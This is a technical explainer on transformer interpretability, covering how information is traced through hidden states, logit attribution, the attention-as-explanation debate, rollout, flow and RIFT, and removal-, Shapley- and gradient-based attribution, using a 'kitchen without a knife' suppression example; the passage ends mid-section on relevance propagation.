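# Tracing information through a transformer's hidden states, and what the traces show when the output is suppressed

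## What is a trace of information in a transformer?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and revise that vector through a stack of layers, partly by copying in information from earlier tokens. Anyone who runs such a model on their own hardware can record every token's vector at every layer. Researchers use these records to follow a piece of information from the word that introduced it, through particular layers, to the word the model outputs. A trace is an account of all or part of that route.

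Traces are most useful when the output text alone can't settle a question. For example, an answer may cite a document that had no effect on it, or a model may avoid a subject even though its internal vectors still contain a lot of information about it.

### One prompt, step by step

Suppose a model is given the prompt "Describe a kitchen without mentioning a knife", adapted from an example in Ramnauth and Scassellati's *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026). It has written "Beside the chopping board lies a" and is about to predict the next token.

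The model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for every token so far. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum kept at each token's position. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, which transforms the vector at a single position. Both read the current sum and add their output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the stream does no processing itself. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. A hidden state is the value of the sum at one position after one layer.

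After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at "a" by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, a sampling rule picks one token, and the procedure repeats with that token appended to the input.

The second run does not start from nothing. A head at a given position reads only that position and earlier ones, so later text can never alter what an earlier position holds. Software therefore computes two vectors per head for each position, a key for matching and a value for copying, and stores them. An earlier position thus reaches later text by two routes: the token sampled there, and the stored keys and values, which hold far more. If "knife" was a likely continuation and lost the draw, the text keeps no mark of it. Whatever made "knife"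 likely may still sit in the store, where every later position can read it. (The last layer's output is an exception. No layer above it exists to make keys and values from it.)

Choosing where to read and choosing what to copy are separate operations in a head. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them as two formulas, where x(j) is the hidden state at position j and d is the size of the head:

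attention weights at i = softmax( x(i) · W_QK · x(j) / √d ), over all j ≤ i

head output at i = sum over j ≤ i of weight(i, j) × x(j) · W_OV

The query-key matrix W_QK determines how much weight each earlier position gets, and the output-value matrix W_OV determines what a position contributes once it has that weight. Elhage and colleagues found a small failure in one-layer models that illustrates this separation. If a head makes both "in mind" and "at bay" more likely after "keep", it must also make "in bay" more likely, because the source word, "keep", determines what the head promotes regardless of whether "in" or "at" came last.

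"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" proposes a thought experiment that later methods rely on heavily. One runs the model once, records all the attention weights, and then runs it again with those weights frozen. In a model made only of attention layers, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens, so they can be written as a sum of separate contributions. This does not explain the frozen weights themselves.

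### A logit as a sum

Since every component adds to the same stream, the final hidden state is a sum, and a token's logit is that sum multiplied by the token's unembedding vector. One can multiply out term by term. If u is the unembedding vector for "knife", then

logit("knife") = embedding · u + (each head's output) · u + (each MLP's output) · u

Each term is the component's direct logit attribution. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) splits the attention terms into pieces, one for each input token. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up those pieces over spans of a prompt to compare two sources of input.

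An invented model has three components, a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of two words. Its unembedding vectors are (2, 1) for "knife" and (1, 2) for "spoon".

| Component | Adds to the stream | "knife" logit | "spoon" logit | "knife" minus "spoon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "a" | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Attention head | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| MLP | (0, 3) | 3 | 6 | −3 |
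| Total | (3, 4) | 10 | 11 | −1 |

"Spoon" wins with a probability of about 73%. Sampling would still print "knife" roughly one time in four.

The formula leaves out normalisation. Real models rescale the hidden state by its overall size before the unembedding, and the additive reading requires treating that scale as a constant. This is harmless when dividing up a single run, since every term is scaled by the same factor, but not when somebody removes a component, because the scale then changes. Removing the MLP's (0, 3), for example, lowers the root mean square of the state from about 3.5 to 2.2, so what remains counts for about 1.6 times as much.

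Some recent models also depart from the plain running sum. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, a design in which each layer reads a weighted mixture of earlier layers' outputs, with weights that depend on those outputs. According to *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026), the motive is that later layers cannot single out early features in an ordinary stream, even though the stream still contains them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a model that uses a version of this design with blocks of eight layers. Freezing the mixing weights turns the mixture back into a sum, but leaves a second set of frozen weights to explain, this one across layers.

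### Target, sources and baseline

An attribution divides credit for a quantity among contributors. Defining one requires choosing a target (the quantity to explain), the sources (the contributors that may receive credit) and a baseline (what each source's contribution is measured against).

Changing the target can reverse the sign of a component's contribution, even though both calculations are correct and describe the same run. With the "knife" logit as the target, the MLP contributes +3 and appears to support "knife". When the target is the "knife" logit minus the "spoon" logit, the same MLP contributes −3 and is the main reason the model prints "spoon", while the embedding's contribution drops from +3 to 0.

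The difference between two logits is usually a more useful target than a single logit. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute meaning, but the gap between two logits equals the gap between their log-probabilities. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) uses this fact to justify working with differences. However, tracing a difference explains one word only relative to another, and someone has to choose the other word. If it had been "cleaver", the MLP might have had no effect on the difference. The target can also be the activity of an internal feature, a direction in the hidden state that tends to stand for one concept.

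The choice of sources matters in the same way. Suppose the head put half its weight on "chopping", from which it copied (3, 1), and half on the prompt's own "knife", from which it copied (1, −1). The halves add up to the head's (2, 0). "Chopping" contributes 3.5 to the "knife" logit and the prompt's "knife" contributes 0.5, but each contributes 1 to the difference. It would therefore be true that the model "mostly relied on *chopping*" for the "knife" logit, but false for the difference.

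Direct logit attribution also has a baseline, though papers seldom mention it. It compares each component with one that adds nothing. Suppose the MLP adds (0, 2) on average whenever the text is about kitchens. Measured against that average, it contributes −1 to the difference on this prompt instead of −3, because most of its push towards "spoon" is usual for text about kitchens. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, warns that the baseline can change scores dramatically. It also recommends checking that a method gives different attributions for different targets. If a method fails this check, its attributions probably describe the input rather than the computation.

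### Present, moved, contributed, used

Suppose a researcher announces that "knife" is in the model at the moment it prints "spoon". Four different claims could stand behind that.

The weakest claim about a trace is that the information is *present* in the hidden states. A read-out from a probe or a lens supports this claim. A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states, while a lens converts a hidden state directly into vocabulary scores. Ramnauth and Scassellati, who trained probes on banned concepts, caution that decoding a concept from a hidden state does not alone show that its representation is active in the computation.

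Saying that information *moved* between positions is a claim about flow. For example, information has moved from "knife" in the prompt to "a" if an attention head at "a" gives weight to "knife" and its output-value matrix passes on something from there. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) hold attention patterns fixed to build graphs of a model's computation. They state that these graphs explain what moved between positions but not why it moved.

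Attribution supports the claim that something contributed to a given target, relative to a given baseline. Testing whether the model used it requires an intervention. In activation patching, the standard method, researchers run the model on a second prompt that lacks the ban, copy one activation from that run into the original run, and check whether the output changes. Interventions also need baselines. Ferrando and colleagues list replacing an activation with zero, noise, an average, or the activation from another example. They note that zeros and noise can push the network into states it never enters on real text, so an effect measured there may be an artefact.

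In practice, one of these claims can be true while another is false. In *InTraVisTo*, Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025) asked a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to reverse the digits of 13843234. It wrote 43234381, swapping the 8 and the 3 near the end. The feed-forward output around the 29th layer decoded to the correct 8, but the stream continued to decode to 3. So the correct digit was present, and one component had written it into the sum, but the model didn't output it in that position. When the researchers forced an 8 into the hidden state, the model put the 8 in the right place but added a stray digit at the end. This test shows that a strong 8 can change the answer, but not that the original, weaker 8 had any effect, and all of these results come from a single prompt.

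*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in a four-layer model whose contribution to the output went largely unused. On a sentence about something in a cupboard, "either on the top or on the", direct logit attribution credited this early head with favouring "bottom" over "top". The credit barely changed when the researchers fed the head unrelated text, so the head could not have been responding to the sentence about the cupboard. Six later heads subtracted about 91% of what it wrote. The arithmetic was right, because the head's term was in the sum, but it would be a mistake to read that term as influence while ignoring the later terms that cancel most of it.

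A transformer can also use information that doesn't contribute directly to the logits. A word such as "without" might add almost nothing to any logit but still strongly affect the output by changing where later heads attend.

### Four ways to keep a word out of the text

A kitchen description with no knife in it can come about in at least four ways, and each leaves something different to trace.

The simplest way to suppress a word is to instruct the model not to use it. But an instruction such as "Without mentioning a knife" puts the word into the context, where it has its own hidden states, keys and values. A read-out that detects "knife" there may be detecting only what the user typed. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore also tested bans that describe the forbidden thing without naming it.

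Training can also suppress a word, with no ban in the prompt. For example, developers can fine-tune a model, training it further on chosen examples, until it describes kitchens without ever saying "knife". The prompt then contains no "knife" for attribution to identify, because the suppression is in the weights. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built 20 such models from Google's Gemma 2 9B in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. Each model gave hints about one secret word that appeared in neither its fine-tuning data nor its prompt, and none said the word when asked directly. For 75% of the models, decoding a middle-to-late layer put the word among the top five candidates on at least one of ten prompts. A separate language model that read only the hints guessed the word for 95% of the models, so a word that a model never says may still be easy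 to recover from its text.

A transformer can cancel information internally without being instructed or specially trained to do so. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies an attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, that lowers a word's logit when earlier layers predict the word and it already appears in the context. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components favour "love". The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. By the paper's measure, this behaviour explains 76.9% of the head's effect. In the kitchen example, a head like this would attend to "knife" in the prompt and subtract from the "knife" logit, regardless of the instructions in the rest of the prompt. Large positive and negative contributions to that logit can then nearly cancel.

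A filter acts after the network has computed its logits. Software sets the logit of "knife" to minus infinity, so sampling can never choose it. In the invented model, this raises the probability of "spoon" from 73% to 100%, while the hidden state stays at (3, 4) and the rest of the table is unchanged. Tracing the network at that position therefore cannot reveal the filter. Only comparing the raw logits with the printed text would reveal it. Runs with and without the filter diverge inside the network only once a different token enters the context.

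*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction and filter on 194 Italian cards from the party game Taboo, where a player describes a word without using five forbidden ones. Gemma 3 4B, another small Google model, kept to the rules on 34.0% of cards when it wasn't told which words to avoid, on 91.2% when the prompt listed them, and on 98.5% when a filter blocked them and words sharing their stems. Pushing the hidden state away from the features that responded most to the forbidden words achieved only 55.7%. This method is crude because it uses one averaged direction at one layer, which may explain some of the shortfall. Candussio and colleagues also warn more generally that a feature can represent a concept cleanly and still have little causal influence on what the model writes.

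## Do attention weights show where information came from?

Researchers have often treated attention weights as explanations, colouring each word by its weight and presenting the darkest words as the reasons for the output. Experiments since 2019 show that the weights are a noisy guide to the actual reasons. They work best when attention operates on plain word vectors, and less well once earlier layers have combined information from different words, as happens in every transformer with more than one layer.

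### The dispute of 2019

Most of the original evidence comes from recurrent networks, usually LSTMs, which process a text one word at a time while updating a running state. A typical classifier ran an LSTM over the text in both directions, so the hidden state for each word could depend on all the others. An attention layer then used the attention weights to take a weighted average of the hidden states, which went straight to an output layer that turned it into a label.

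Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two conditions for calling attention weights a faithful explanation. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested the first condition by comparing attention with gradients (how quickly the output changes as a word's input changes) and deletion (how much the output changes without the word). On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 would mean that both ranked the words in the same order. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was only about 0.1. On all but one dataset, gradients and deletion agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

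To test the second condition, they changed the attention weights but not the hidden states. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" and the alternative weights on "was", yet the model's score was 0.01 both times. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in those records were decisive.

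This shows that the final step of such a classifier is often insensitive to how it averages the hidden states. Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection, in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), was that the model may be unable to produce the alternative weights. The search treated the weights as free numbers and chose them separately for each text. Film reviews in the dataset average 179 words and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same result.

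Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete adversary models to match the original model's predictions with different attention weights. On the film reviews, one adversary scored about as well as the original (an F1 of 0.905 against 0.902), although its weights differed from the original's by 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.693. Very different weights can therefore produce similar predictions, but the free search had made this look easier than it was.

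They then used both sets of weights to guide a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with the adversary's. The trained weights evidently contain information about which words matter for the task, but this does not show that the LSTM's own prediction depended on the words with the highest weights.

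Part of the disagreement was about the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted an account of why the model made its prediction, and thought two incompatible accounts could not both be right. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention might provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one. They also distinguished plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which match the computation. They partly conceded the point about faithfulness, writing that the existence of adversaries should make anyone who wants one true account from attention cautious.

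*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that the adversary test narrows the search for alternative attention weights, because an adversary trained to copy the original model's mistakes will tend to learn the same patterns and so similar attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the test did not produce different weights on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another. If the objection is right, this failure is only weak evidence that no alternative weights exist.

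In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked the narrower question of whether attention weights correctly rank the hidden states that the attention layer reads by their importance to the output. They removed hidden states by setting their weights to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and ran the output layer again. Removing the hidden state with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but in the vast majority of texts it did not change the predicted label. They also removed hidden states one by one until the label changed. In ten of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, removing hidden states in order of gradient took fewer removals than removing them in order of attention weight for more than half the texts.

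Their most relevant result for transformers came from varying how much the model mixed information between words before the attention layer. When attention read plain word vectors, the label changed after far fewer removals, and the weights ranked items about as well as gradients or better. Recurrent mixing made the weights much less informative. Jain and Wallace found the same contrast in film reviews, where the correlation with gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 in a model that processed each word separately. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that the hidden state at a word's position does not represent only that word. A high weight on the position of "waste" means that the layer read that hidden state, which may by then summarise half the review.

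Transformers have this gap from the second layer on. The rest of the 2019 evidence applies to them less directly. Serrano and Smith did not test multi-head attention or self-attention, in which each position in a text draws on other positions in the same text, and they warned that these might behave differently. Changing the attention weights in an early layer of a transformer also changes the hidden states that all later heads use, so there is no single set of weights to alter while everything else stays fixed. Label changes are also a poor measure for a language model, because almost any change might alter the next word. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how the dispute pushed researchers towards removing heads and measuring the effect.

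### Why a large weight can carry little

Even within one layer, a position with a large attention weight may add little to a head's output, because the transformed value vector that the weight multiplies (x(j) · W_OV in the notation used earlier) can be short. If a head gives weight 0.8 to a position whose transformed vector has length 0.1, that position contributes a vector of length 0.08. A position with weight 0.2 and a transformed vector of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.4, which is five times as long.

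*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight, and applied this to BERT, an early Google transformer. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives very large weights to punctuation and to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. The paper found that these tokens contribute little, because their vectors tend to be short where their weights are large. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69.

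The likely reason is that the softmax forces a head's weights to sum to one. A head with nothing useful to copy in a given text must still put its weight somewhere, and putting it on a token with a short value vector adds little to the head's output. Large language models also put disproportionate weight on the first few tokens, called attention sinks (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026, *RIFT*). Kobayashi and colleagues measured only BERT and a translation model, so their results do not establish how short the value vectors at these sinks are.

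BERT appears to discount common words in a similar way. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but a word's attention weight had almost no relation to how common it was. A heatmap of attention weights would therefore miss most of the discounting of words like "the".

In the translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues tried to identify which German word corresponds to which English word. Using vector lengths instead of attention weights cut the error rate in the best layer from 29.8% to 25.0%. GIZA++, a dedicated alignment program, had an error rate of 21.0%. These error rates are measured against the correct alignment, but a translation model need not rely on the correct German word every time.

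Vector length also leaves out direction. A long vector can raise the logit of the word the model outputs, lower it, or affect something else. A heatmap of the copy-suppression head described earlier would highlight the word whose logit the head was lowering.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, built a test for this kind of error. It finds the input token with the largest score in absolute value, removes that token, and records the change in the model's confidence in its original answer:

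change = confidence with the token − confidence without it

The explanation fails on that input if the score and the change have opposite signs. Attention weights are never negative, so raw attention fails whenever removing the top token makes the model more confident.

Liu and colleagues ran the test on nine explanation methods across six tasks, and most performed poorly. Raw attention and attention multiplied by vector length were among the worst. Neither can give a negative score, so the correction by Kobayashi and colleagues improves the estimate of size but can't fix the sign. Multiplying attention by its gradient, which can be negative, reduced the failures considerably. The test checks only one token per input, so a method can pass while ranking all the other tokens badly. The transformers in the study answered questions about images, and the text-only tasks used LSTMs and convolutional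 networks, so the results don't give failure rates for current language models.

### Following attention through several layers

A word's hidden state differs from the word itself, so an obvious fix is to trace attention back through the layers to the original words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two ways of doing this, attention rollout and attention flow, in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*.

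Rollout averages the attention weights of all heads in each layer. To account for the residual stream, it then gives half of the total weight to attention and half to the position's own state from the previous layer. Multiplying the resulting matrices across layers gives each input token's share in the final state at each position.

Take an invented two-layer model reading three tokens, "knife", "board" and "a". The columns list the weights on those tokens in that order, and only the last position matters in layer 2. (The zero in the last row is a simplification, since softmax weights are always slightly above zero.)

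| Layer and reading position | Average attention | After adding the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "knife" | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Layer 1, "board" | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| Layer 1, "a" | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |
| Layer 2, "a" | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 |

In layer 2, "a" takes 0.4 of its state from the position of "board" and 0.6 from its own. By then 0.4 of the state at "board" came from "knife", as did 0.3 of the state at "a". The rollout shares are therefore:

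"knife" = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.34

"board" = 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30

"a" = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

The attention in layer 2 alone would suggest that "knife" was irrelevant and "board" dominant. Rollout gives "knife" slightly more weight than "board", because part of the information that moved from "board" to "a" had come from "knife" one layer earlier.

Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes. For each input token, it computes the largest amount that could flow to the final position without exceeding any pipe's capacity, with everything that enters an intermediate point also leaving it. From "knife", up to 0.4 can pass through "board" and up to 0.3 through "a", for a total of 0.7. It calculates each token's score separately, so the scores do not have to sum to one.

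Both methods have the same faults as the attention weights. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) states rollout's central assumption that the identities of the input tokens combine linearly in proportion to attention. If the value vector passing from "knife" to "board" were zero, the 0.34 would not change. The calculation leaves out the MLPs, which can transform or erase the heads' output. Every score is positive, so a suppressing word looks the same as a supporting one. Averaging over heads also hides a single head that does all the relevant copying.

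Rollout and flow also have no target, in the sense defined earlier. The three shares above are the same whether we explain the logit of "knife" or "spoon", although quite different tokens could influence each logit.

Abnar and Zuidema found that attention rollout and attention flow both correlated better than raw attention with gradients and with the effect of blanking out each token. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), Chefer, Gur and Wolf pointed out that the study compared the two methods only with raw attention and used no benchmark independent of its BERT model. They left attention flow out of their own experiments because it was too slow.

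### What the 2026 work changes

Rollout and flow have another problem in models that generate text. Because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, an early token has more routes to the final position than a late one. In a model with 28 layers, Jin and colleagues count 28 routes from the token just before the final position and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. Methods that add up routes therefore tend to give early tokens higher scores, regardless of their content.

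Their alternative, RIFT, scores each token by its single best route. It treats a weight as an electrical conductance, so a link with weight 0.1 has a resistance of 10. The method adds up the resistances along each route, and the score is the inverse of the smallest total. In the invented model, the best route from "board" has a resistance of 1/0.6 + 1/0.4, or about 4.2. Both usable routes from "knife" have a resistance of 5.

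| Token | Rollout | Attention flow | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "knife" | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| "board" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| "a" | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

"Knife" scores higher than "board" under rollout and flow because it has two moderate routes. RIFT counts only one of them, so it ranks "board" higher. We can't tell from the arithmetic which order is right, because that depends on what the model does with the words.

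Jin and colleagues therefore compared the scores with the effects of interventions. They used 576 prompts and four small open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. Some prompts asked for a letter from a list of records, and others for a word from a Wikipedia paragraph. In each prompt they replaced 12 tokens, one at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed. RIFT's rank correlation with these effects was between 0.52 and 0.68, depending on the dataset. Rollout, flow and plain distance from the answer never exceeded 0.37. On the Qwen3 models, flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts, so it measured little except position.

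This result is more favourable to attention weights than the 2019 experiments were, because RIFT uses only attention weights. However, the tasks suited RIFT. Every answer was a single token that the model could copy from the prompt or find by following a chain of records, and moving a token from one place to another is what attention does most directly. In the prompts with records, much of RIFT's success came from separating the relevant record from the rest. Among the other tokens, its correlation with the effects was only 0.19 to 0.33. The prompts had at most 307 tokens and the largest model had 4 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to long contexts or much larger models.

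RIFT does not solve the problem of sign. The main comparison used only the size of each effect, and when Jin and colleagues included the direction, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.47. Replacing the plain weights with the vector lengths of Kobayashi and colleagues made little difference on the record tasks and slightly worsened the results on Wikipedia text. This may be because the 12 tokens were ordinary words rather than separators and punctuation, where weight and vector length disagree most.

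It is still unclear why one route predicts influence so well. Jin and colleagues hypothesize that content travels through a few strong routes, while the many weak ones mostly add a position effect. A theoretical result from earlier in the year is consistent with this. In *InfoFlow*, Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied how many parameters a transformer needs to compute a given function to a given precision. They prove that a softmax head needs few parameters to retrieve the token with the highest attention score, but that retrieving the second or third highest takes a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the length of the text. Intuitively, a head can sharpen its scores until nearly all the weight falls on the highest-scoring token, but sharpening can't single out the second highest.

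The InfoFlow framework records, for every position and layer, the set of input positions whose information could still be accessible there. Under its rule for highest-score retrieval, a position keeps its own set and, for each head, adds the set of the position that head scores highest. If each layer of the invented model had one head, "a" would have access to "knife" and itself after layer 1, and to all three tokens after layer 2.

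Attention can also carry information when its weights are spread over several positions. Yu and colleagues trained a one-layer network to add up the first three items of a sequence, and it learned to give each of them a weight of one third. InfoFlow has a separate rule for such fixed positions, and another for heads that gather information from the whole text. Its sets describe what information a hidden state could contain, not whether the model used it. Yu and colleagues designed the framework to predict which tasks a transformer can learn efficiently, and the experiments behind its rules used networks of one or two layers. It does not measure what contributed to a particular answer from a trained language model.

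## How is an output attributed to earlier tokens?

Attention rollout and attention flow give a token the same score regardless of the output word being explained. Most other attribution methods start from a target, such as the logit of "knife", and divide it among the earlier tokens. Some remove tokens and rerun the model, some use gradients, and some pass the output score backwards through the network layer by layer. These methods often give different results for the same model and text, mostly because they differ in how they credit tokens that act together and in what they compare the text with.

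### Removing tokens

Leave-one-out extends the deletion test from the 2019 attention experiments to any target:

leave-one-out score of token i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

Here f(x) is the target for the full text x. If the logit of "knife" is 10 for the full text and 7 when "chopping" is removed, then "chopping" scores 3. If removing "without" raises the logit to 12, "without" scores −2. Because the token is actually removed from the text, the score shows that it affected the target by some route, and includes any effect it had on where later heads attend.

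Removing tokens one at a time from a 300-token prompt takes 301 runs, one for the full text and one for each removal. Removal can also produce text unlike anything in the training data. Taking "knife" out of "Describe a kitchen without mentioning a knife" leaves an incomplete sentence, which may itself cause part of the change in the output. Bau Lab describes a method, ReAGent, that replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. This keeps the text natural, but each token's score then depends on the substitute.

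Leave-one-out also deals awkwardly with combinations of tokens. If either of two tokens is enough to produce the output, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero. If the output needs both, each gets credit for all of it. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, make this precise by splitting the target into effects of single inputs and interaction effects of groups. They compare leave-one-out with the Shapley value, a method from game theory:

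leave-one-out score of i = effect of i alone + every interaction that involves i

Shapley score of i = effect of i alone + an equal share of every interaction that involves i

To calculate a Shapley value, one starts with no tokens, adds them in a random order, and records how much the target changes when token i arrives. The score is the average over all possible orders:

Shapley score of i = sum over sets S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

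Here d is the number of tokens, v(S) is the target when only the tokens in S are present, and the first bracket is the probability that exactly those tokens arrive before i. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that this is the only division that meets four conditions. The scores add up to the whole change in the target, interchangeable tokens score the same, a token that never changes the target scores zero, and the scores for a sum of targets are the sums of the scores for each target.

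The exact calculation needs a value for every subset of tokens, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible for more than 20 inputs. A 300-token prompt has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets. Researchers therefore estimate the result from a random sample of token orderings and accept some error.

Computing Shapley values also requires choosing what replaces a removed word. Software can use a fixed token, words from other texts, or words that are likely given the remaining ones. The last two choices are equivalent only if the words are statistically independent, which they never are in ordinary language. If "chopping" nearly always precedes "board", for example, a text with only one of them is unusual. Shapley averaging uses far more of these unusual texts than leave-one-out does.

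### Gradients

Gradient times input multiplies each number in a token's embedding by its gradient (how quickly the target changes with that number) and adds up the products:

gradient-times-input score of token i = sum over k of x(i, k) × ∂f/∂x(i, k)

One forward and one backward pass give the scores for all tokens. Deng and colleagues describe this as a first-order Taylor expansion. It estimates how the target would change if a token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the target changes linearly with the embedding.

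Neural networks are rarely linear. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives x no credit, even though setting x to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

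Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

integrated-gradients score of i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average gradient is therefore 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

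This is an instance of completeness, the property that the scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′). Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at a finite number of points, so comparing the scores' total with f(x) − f(x′) is a way to check the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5%, but they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Even when the total is correct, the individual scores may be wrong.

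They also applied the method to a network that sorted questions by the type of answer. "How many" counted as evidence for a numerical answer, as expected. But in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question. Attribution is useful for finding this kind of error because the predicted type was correct, so the output alone did not reveal the problem.

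For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings. Although no real text has such embeddings, they argue that zero works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. Bau Lab lists padding tokens, average embeddings and unrelated text as alternatives. Most points between a zero vector and a word's embedding don't correspond to any word, so integrated gradients also has the problem of unnatural inputs. The UDIG variant follows a curved path that stays closer to real word embeddings.

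### Why the methods disagree

A simple product of two inputs shows the disagreement. Let f = x₁ × x₂, with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. The inputs could represent two words that raise a logit only when they appear together.

Suppose the output is x₁x₂ and both inputs equal 1. Removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 1. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which equals 1, so gradient times input also gives each input a score of 1. Under both methods, the scores sum to 2, although the output is 1. Integrated gradients averages each input's gradient as both inputs increase together from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ rises from 0 to 1 along the way, so its average is 0.5. The same is true for x₂, so each input scores 0.5.

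Leave-one-out and gradient times input agree here because a product is linear in each input when the other is fixed. The two methods give different scores for other small functions. In this table, each cell lists the scores of x₁ and x₂, and the baseline is always zero.

| Function | Inputs | Leave-one-out | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ × x₂ (both needed) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
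| x₁ + x₂ − x₁ × x₂ (either is enough) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Smaller of x₁ and x₂ | 1, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| x₁ × x₂, but at most 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In the last row the output is 1, and the attributions from the first three methods add up to 2, 0 and 1. The product has reached its ceiling, so small changes to the inputs have no effect, but removing either input still reduces the output to 0.

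Even the two methods with correct totals disagree on the third row. Integrated gradients increases both inputs in proportion, so x₁ is the smaller one at every point on the line and gets all the credit. Shapley adds one input at a time and credits the one added second. Each input is second in half of the orders, so they split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss this example, consider the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

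The baseline can change the attribution just as much. In the product example, Sarpong and Commey move the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Integrated gradients then attributes 0 to x₁ and the full 1 to x₂, because x₁ is the same in the baseline and the input. Similarly, a baseline that keeps a prompt's instructions and blanks out everything else gives the instructions no credit, however strongly they affect the model's answer.

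### Passing the score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the output score as a quantity called relevance and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, from the last layer to the first. The conservation rule requires the total to stay the same from layer to layer, so that the tokens' relevance adds up to the output score. For a neuron that adds up its inputs, the usual rule divides relevance in proportion to what each input added:

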